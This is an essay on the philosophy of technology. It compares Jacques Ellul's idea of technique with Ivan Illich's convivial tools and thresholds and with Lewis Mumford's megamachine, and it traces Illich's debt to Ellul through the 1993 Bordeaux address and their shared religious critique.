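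That exception is close to what Illich was asking for, although he saw austerity as a condition of friendship, while Ellul saw it as deprivation. Illich thought it "highly improbable" that people would accept several limits to growth without a catastrophe. He hoped a crisis would bring together groups with different interests, each with its own reasons for wanting less power in society. Neither man expected ordinary politics to be enough, but Illich thought citizens could prepare for its breakdown, and he tried to tell them how.

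Franco and Arrobbio (2022), in *The Contribution of Ellul and Illich's Thought to the Design of Appropriate Machines*, call Illich's suggestions "a sort of operational translation of Ellul's insights". They describe a thresher designed in Turin for mountain farmers who grow small amounts of wheat. One or two people turn the cranks, bicycle-style chains carry the power, and an electric motor can assist. An earlier comparison of threshing machines had found that extra power raised output most when power was low, and that energy efficiency was highest at levels comparable to human effort. Franco and Arrobbio take this as confirmation of Illich. The finding does show that a small machine can be a good one, but grain per unit of energy doesn't measure fairness or dependence, which are what Illich's thresholds concern. It also doesn't address Ellul's doubt about whether a society that can build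 the bigger machine will keep choosing the smaller one.

### Mumford's tools, technics and megamachine

Lewis Mumford began writing about these questions well before Ellul or Illich. In *Technics and Civilization* (1934) he distinguished tools from machines by how far they work independently of the user's skill and strength. A carpenter's chisel depends on both, while an automatic loom needs little of either. He saw a similar progression from utensils, such as pots, to utilities, such as aqueducts, as the process became more specialized and impersonal. Mumford's account anticipates Illich's contrast between hand tools and power tools, though Illich made no use of it. Mitcham finds Mumford's version somewhat impressionistic. Even when Mumford analysed the influence of the mechanical clock, he did not relate that influence to how a clock is built.

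Thirty years later, in the essay "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics" (1964), Mumford asked who is in command. Democratic technics are small in scale, and the farmers or craftsmen who use them also direct them. Authoritarian technics are large and powerful, and a central authority runs them. Mumford thought the two had existed side by side since the earliest civilizations, but that the authoritarian kind had only recently begun to offer people comfort in exchange for obedience. The blog post *Destructive Scale*, on The Frailest Thing, reproduces his account of this bargain. People may have whatever the system provides if they ask for nothing else and take everything it offers, in the quantities that "the system, rather than the person, requires". Illich's radical monopoly is a similar bargain but covers one need at a time.

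In *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970, Mumford argued that the first complex machine was made of people. The kings of ancient Egypt, with their priests and officials, organized great numbers of labourers into a single mechanism that built the pyramids. He called this a megamachine and thought modern states had rebuilt it with armies, bureaucracies, computers and nuclear weapons.

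| | Ellul | Illich | Mumford |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in control | Technique as a whole, acting through people who have absorbed its standards | Tools past their second threshold, with the professions and managers who run them | Rulers and officials who organize people as a machine, helped by a general belief in its benefits |
| When it began | By the nineteenth century | In attitudes that formed before the Industrial Revolution, with the second thresholds mostly in the mid-twentieth century | In the first kingdoms, about five thousand years ago |
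| Whether people can reverse it | Only through voluntary limits, which contradict the system | Yes, through political limits, probably after a crisis | Yes, if they stop believing in it and withdraw their support |

Mumford's early date creates a difficulty for Ellul, because a method of organizing labourers counts as technique on Ellul's definition. Ellul could answer that Egyptian methods governed a few great projects, whereas modern techniques reach into every field and depend on one another. In that case, the links between techniques make modern technique different, and the search for efficiency is much older. Illich also wrote about pyramids, those of Teotihuacan in Mexico, but he stressed that human muscle had been enough to build them. He saw a greater break at industrialization than Mumford did, because engines freed rulers from their dependence on muscle.

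Both men cite Mumford. Illich quotes him at length on mining, which Mumford thought had set the pattern for later industry by its disregard for workers and the landscape. Illich also adopts Mumford's word "mega-machine". He writes that an American farmhand who has no power tools but must keep up with farms that have them feels "used like a component".

Ellul mentions Mumford in six notes to *The Technological System*, mostly with approval. He says Mumford came very close to the idea of a technological system but wrongly treated it as a product of automation. He also cites Mumford's view that the only real purpose of technics is to increase power, and offers it as support for his own claim that technology has no purpose. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because power is something that particular people want, and Mumford could name the kings and generals who wanted it. Ellul does refer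 to people when he writes that technology "wants" something, which he explains is shorthand for the attitudes of technicians. But he thinks the system formed those attitudes, so replacing the technicians would change little.

### How far the two are compatible

In his 2024 comparison, Chastenet argues that Ellul and Illich largely agreed. Both wanted to limit the growth of modern societies, and both started from the person at the end of the chain, such as the patient or the tenant. He calls Ellul an avowed anarchist and Illich "an anarchist who did not know he was one". He also sees a religious affinity between them. Illich admired Hugh of Saint-Victor, a twelfth-century theologian who regarded tools as a modest remedy for human weakness after the Fall rather than a means of dominating nature, and Chastenet finds this view compatible with Ellul's.

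Chastenet also says that Illich "wrongly accuses" Ellul of "painting everything black", though he gives no source for the accusation. He replies that both men held that people must never give up. His defence succeeds on the effects of technique, because Ellul's doctrine of ambivalence includes the benefits. Illich's complaint has more merit when applied to the prospects for change. Ellul wrote in *The Technological Society* that he could see "not even a beginning of a solution", and the four notes on Illich contain none.

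The case for compatibility is therefore stronger on what the two men valued than on causes. Chastenet says they fully agreed that the industrial system's own dynamics drive it to excess. Illich described institutions that escalate by themselves, but he also blamed a prejudice about how to use science, and people can give up a prejudice. If Ellul was right about the system's law of development, giving up that prejudice would not be enough.

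Mitcham (2023), in *Postscript*, adds that Ellul found the damage in social relations, and Illich in the body and its frustrated abilities. This difference affects their politics, because people resist a harm only if they notice it. Ellul thought people mostly would not notice, and in a passage that Franco and Arrobbio quote, he compares them to a man of the twelfth century, who would never have dreamed of objecting to trees or rain. Illich relied on the people who suffer a harm to demand limits, so he needed them to keep feeling it, as a driver stuck in traffic might still remember being able to walk to work.

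## The 1993 Bordeaux address and what Illich owed to Ellul

Illich gave his fullest account of what he owed to Ellul in a speech at "Technique and Society in the Work of Jacques Ellul", a small international conference held at the university in Bordeaux from 11 to 13 November 1993. Ellul, who was 81 and frail, attended the speech. He died six months later, on 19 May 1994.

Illich jokingly addressed Ellul as "Maître Jacques". Chastenet explains that the name comes from a Molière play and is a French idiom for a jack-of-all-trades, which Illich turned into a mark of respect for his master. Illich said he had only followed in Ellul's footsteps.

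Accounts differ on when Illich spoke. Chastenet recalls that he opened the conference, but Mitcham, writing in *The Ellul Forum* (2023), places the speech in the closing session, immediately after a few words from Ellul. The closing session is more likely. *Technology in Society* later printed both speeches as *Statements by Jacques Ellul and Ivan Illich* (1995), with a summary that also places them at the close, and Monoskop's reference page *Jacques Ellul* lists a version of Illich's text dated 13 November, the last day of the conference.

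The versions also differ on how long Ellul had influenced Illich. In the French that Chastenet quotes, Ellul had changed Illich's path "depuis trente ans" (for thirty years). The English text, as the blog post *Ivan Illich and Jacques Ellul* (2013) quotes it, has "forty years". That would date the influence to 1953, before Ellul had published *La Technique*. Illich says in the same speech that he first read the book in 1965, so thirty must be roughly right.

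The English text first appeared in July 1994 as "An Address to 'Master Jacques'" in The Ellul Forum's *In Memory of Jacques Ellul, 1912–1994*. The *Bulletin of Science, Technology and Society* printed it the same year, and the French proceedings came out as *Sur Jacques Ellul*. In his own statement, Ellul thanked the people and traditions that had contributed most to his work, including his close friend Bernard Charbonneau, an agnostic who had criticized industrial society since the 1930s.

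### From a gift to "Moloch, the system"

Illich told the conference that technique "entered my existence in 1965 in Santa Barbara". He had not yet written any of the books that made him famous when John Wilkinson gave him a copy of *The Technological Society* at a research centre there run by the educator Robert Hutchins. Wilkinson had just translated the book, after a strong recommendation from Aldous Huxley, the author of *Brave New World*.

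He then said that Ellul's concept had allowed him to find a threshold in education, transport, medicine and science. The blog post *Technique, Perception, and Friendship* reproduces the passage, which describes the threshold in four ways. At the threshold, a project absorbs its client into the tool, "conceptually and physically". Products that people consume start to consume in turn, as a car uses up its owner's working hours. The technical environment turns the people caught in it into numbers; a patient, for example, becomes a set of test results. Finally, technology becomes "Moloch, the system", a reference to the god in the Hebrew Bible to whom parents sacrifice their children.

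The threshold Illich described in 1993 differs slightly from the one in *Tools for Conviviality*. In 1973 his second watershed was the point where an institution began to do more harm than good, and a person could in principle compare the two. Three of the four descriptions from 1993 instead concern what becomes of the person, and someone absorbed by a hospital may still be getting excellent treatment. Illich was therefore describing his early work in terms he had developed later, which makes the speech less direct evidence of what he took from Ellul in 1965.

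He also argued that, in a society that has become a system, the instruments people build to extend their sight and hearing make the senses useless. These instruments keep people from touching reality and train them for "interactive communication" instead. People then consume images and sounds to dull the pain of having lost reality.

Stated this generally, the argument is too strong. A hearing aid lets its wearer hear voices again, and a microscope shows things the unaided eye cannot see. The argument works better for devices that replace something people could have perceived directly, such as a satellite navigator that saves a driver from looking for landmarks. Illich did not separate these cases in the passage. Ellul had made some of the same points in *La parole humiliée* (1981), his book on how images displace the spoken word. Cérézuelle, in *La technique et la chair*, finds the terms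 of Ellul's book very close to Illich's.

As a remedy, Illich proposed an asceticism, or disciplined recovery, of the senses. He took his model from the Rule of St Benedict, the sixth-century guide to monastic life, and contrasted its "chaste look" with the lust of the eyes. He thought people needed this discipline to renounce technique, and he wanted them to renounce it because it was a "definitive obstacle to friendship".

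Friendship was already part of Illich's argument in 1973. In the introduction to *Tools for Conviviality*, he followed Aristotle and Aquinas in defining austerity as a virtue that excludes only those enjoyments that damage personal relationships. But at that time he expected citizens to practise austerity by passing laws and bringing lawsuits, while in Bordeaux he offered a remedy that a few friends could begin without a vote. Chastenet dates the change to the late 1970s, when Illich moved away from politics and lost most of his fame.

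### How much Illich took from Ellul

Illich gave his testimony at a ceremony for an old and ailing man, and he was generous with this kind of praise. In October 1994, for example, he gave a lecture in honour of Leopold Kohr, an Austrian-born economist who taught in Puerto Rico while Illich worked there in the late 1950s. In *The Breakdown of Nations* (1957), Kohr argued that most social misery comes from societies growing too big.

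Illich's thresholds are closer to Kohr's idea than to Ellul's. Under Ellul's doctrine of ambivalence, harm accompanies benefit from the start, whereas Illich thought a tool turned harmful only past a certain size or power. He could not have derived this view from ambivalence alone, and he worked it out through his own studies of schools, traffic and medicine.

*Tools for Conviviality* shows little sign of a debt to Ellul. Mitcham points out that it has only two footnotes, one to Hugo Rahner's *Man at Play* and the other to Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man*. Since two footnotes leave out nearly everyone Illich had read, Ellul's absence from them is little evidence against a debt.

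The acknowledgments are more informative, since Illich names over fifty people there. He singles out six as the most decisive influences on his ideas: Valentina Borremans, Greer Taylor, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, Hermann Schwember and Abraham Diaz Gonzales. Ellul is not one of the six. However, the book grew out of joint work at CIDOC, the research centre in Mexico that Borremans directed, and authors usually thank people who discussed a manuscript with them ahead of those whose books they read years earlier.

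The best evidence in the book itself for a debt to Ellul is how broadly Illich uses the word "tool". Like Ellul's "technique", it covers rules and organizations as well as machines, because all of these are rationally designed. According to Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary*, Illich chose a different word because he wanted to break the subject into separate parts and also to include intangible products such as education. He thus kept roughly the scope of Ellul's concept but gave up Ellul's claim that techniques form a single whole.

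Even this resemblance may have another explanation. Mitcham notes that the American pragmatist John Dewey also counted institutions and methods of inquiry as tools. Mitcham lists Ellul, Lewis Mumford and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan among the writers before Illich who held that artifacts have consequences whatever their users intend.

Religion and medieval thought shaped Illich at least as much. In *El horizonte de Ivan Illich*, Márquez Muñoz quotes Illich's close friend Lee Hoinacki, who said that nobody could understand Illich's work outside a Western tradition that began with the Greeks and flourished in the Middle Ages. Hugh of Saint-Victor, whom Illich called his twelfth-century "friend", gave him a religious reason for keeping tools modest. But Illich's book on Hugh, *In the Vineyard of the Text*, came out only in 1993, and the thresholds Illich proposed in 1973 do not depend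 on Hugh.

Ellul probably gave Illich his subject by showing him that schools, hospitals and motorways could be studied together as products of one way of thinking. This was a large influence, and it fits Illich's own word for what he had received, an "orientation". But Illich did not get the thresholds, the test for a convivial tool or the argument about counterproductivity from Ellul.

### Illich's regret about the word "tool"

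By the time he spoke in Bordeaux, Illich had begun to doubt the term "tool", on which he had built his best-known theory. In conversations with the Canadian broadcaster David Cayley, published in 2005 as *The Rivers North of the Future*, he said he was at fault for persuading serious readers that "it makes sense to talk about a school system as a social tool".

Jean Robert (1937–2020), a Swiss architect who settled in Mexico and designed composting toilets, examined this regret in "Goodbye to Tools", which he wrote shortly before his death. It appeared in the 2023 issue of The Ellul Forum that Mitcham introduced. Robert says that a tool requires distance from its user. A carpenter, for example, can pick up a hammer or leave it on the bench. In the 1970s Illich believed that people could still approach a hospital or a school in much the same way, deciding whether to use it for their own purposes.

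A former student, Max Peschek, persuaded him that this was wrong. Peschek led a seminar in Bremen on "the fundamental mistake of Ivan Illich", and argued that anyone who uses a system becomes part of it. Illich thought a new age had begun around 1980, in which the distance was disappearing. Robert's example is the Windows operating system, which he says engulfs its users.

Mitcham had already objected that hammers and schools become unconvivial in different ways. Illich had a different reason for his regret, which was that he now thought the user had changed. People who live inside a system come to see themselves as systems too, for instance as an immune system that must keep its balance whatever happens around it. They stop demanding rights and ask only for fewer faults and better adjustment. Because they have adopted the system's description of themselves, they have no separate point of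 view from which to object. Radical monopoly was less complete, since drivers in Los Angeles may have no alternative to the car but can still resent it.

The date of this change is doubtful. Robert himself says that a school is not a tool if pupils cannot leave when they want, and compulsory schooling is much older than 1980. Many people also still complain about hospitals and software, so they have kept some distance from them. Illich never revised the early books, and Robert suspects that Illich's self-criticism was partly rhetorical, a way of drawing attention to a change that he and his friends had felt but could not yet name.

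Mitcham quotes another essay by Robert, "Beyond Tools, Means, and Ends" (2023), which connects this change to Ellul. Robert writes that the two men worked "on parallel tracks". Ellul began with the technological society and Illich with convivial tools, and both later turned to the word "system" because their first concepts no longer described what they saw. In Robert's view, both regarded the system as the West's betrayal of its calling to freedom. Tools are compatible with freedom only while people can take them up and put them down, which requires strict limits on their power, size and number.

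Ellul and Illich used the word somewhat differently. In *Le Système technicien* (1977), Ellul was mainly concerned with how techniques connect with one another, while Illich was concerned with what happens between one person and a device. The two ideas support each other, because it is harder to put down a device when many others depend on it. Illich may well have taken the word from Ellul, whose book came first, but he thanked Peschek for correcting him.

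They also disagreed about when the change had begun. In 1973 Illich assumed that people everywhere had always thought of a tool as a means to any purpose they chose. He later decided that this idea began in medieval Europe and was now ending. Ellul placed the decisive break much later, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

### The corruption of the best

The two men also shared a religious explanation of how the West had come to this point. In *The Subversion of Christianity*, which appeared in English in 1986, Ellul asked how the churches had helped produce a society so contrary to the gospel. He thought they had turned a message of freedom into a religion, a moral code and a support for those in power. An article in the 2023 issue of *The Ellul Forum* quotes his complaint that Christianity had "left the Holy Spirit unemployed".

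Illich used an old Latin maxim, *corruptio optimi pessima*, "the corruption of the best is the worst". His main example was the parable of the Good Samaritan, which he read as freeing people to care for anyone they met, even an enemy. The Church then tried to guarantee this care with rules and hostels, and an act of free choice became a service that an institution owed its clients. Illich thought modern schools, hospitals and welfare agencies had inherited this attempt to guarantee care. Mitcham sums up the idea as "technological system as secularized church" and says that Ellul shared it.

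Chastenet also finds an echo of Ellul's "subversion" in Illich's maxim. The two ideas are similar, but the historical claim behind them is hard to test. The Roman army had hospitals before the Church did, so Christianity cannot explain every institution that cares for the sick. Illich's claim is more plausible as an explanation of the belief that everyone has needs that some professional ought to meet.

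Illich thought the corruption was worse because what had been corrupted was good, and late in life he drew darker conclusions from this. In *Ivan Illich*, a lecture he gave in Rome in May 2026, Cayley recalls that in 1992 Illich refused to make apocalyptic statements and said, "I'd rather stay in history." Five years later Illich told him that the present age might be "quite close to the end of the world". Illich had come to connect modern institutions with the "mystery of iniquity" in the Second Letter to the Thessalonians, an evil that he believed had entered the world with the Incarnation, when God became human in Christ.

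According to Chastenet, Illich complained that Ellul painted everything black, but the same complaint could apply to Illich's own last years. Ellul's theology left more room for a reversal. He defined hope as a "passion for the impossible", which begins when people can do nothing more for themselves, and he urged believers to provoke a silent God into coming near again.

Cérézuelle traces both critiques to the Incarnation. In an early theological book, *Présence au monde moderne* (1948), Ellul argued that in Christ the end and the means are the same. A good purpose therefore cannot justify a means that diminishes the people who use or undergo it, such as assembly-line work, however efficient. Illich concluded that if God took on flesh, people should know the world and one another chiefly through their own senses, and that a technique that replaces this contact with measurements betrays the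 Incarnation.

Cérézuelle admits that much of this is his own reconstruction, because neither man set out the connection in detail. Illich deliberately kept quiet about it because, he said, anyone in the recent Catholic tradition who claims to speak as a theologian takes on the authority of the hierarchy, and he did not claim that authority. Cérézuelle also finds a very similar argument in Charbonneau, who was agnostic but considered himself an heir to the Christian idea of freedom. If Charbonneau could reach this critique from that inheritance, Illich could have done so without Ellul.

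Ellul, a Protestant, and Illich, a Catholic, differed most over what an individual should do. Mitcham writes that Ellul "seeks to live by faith alone", while Illich tries to recover the body and the pleasures of a shared table. Ellul wrote in 1948 that the most useful thing a Christian could do was simply to live, since a life is not efficient and could show everyone how little techniques achieve. Illich thought that people first had to relearn how to see and touch. In *Philosophy… Artifacts… Friendship*, Illich (1996) wrote that anyone beginning a life of prayer now had a task the saints had not faced, because engineered things had largely replaced the water, soil and weather that once pointed people to God. He asked readers not to take him for a technophobe and said he was arguing for detachment.
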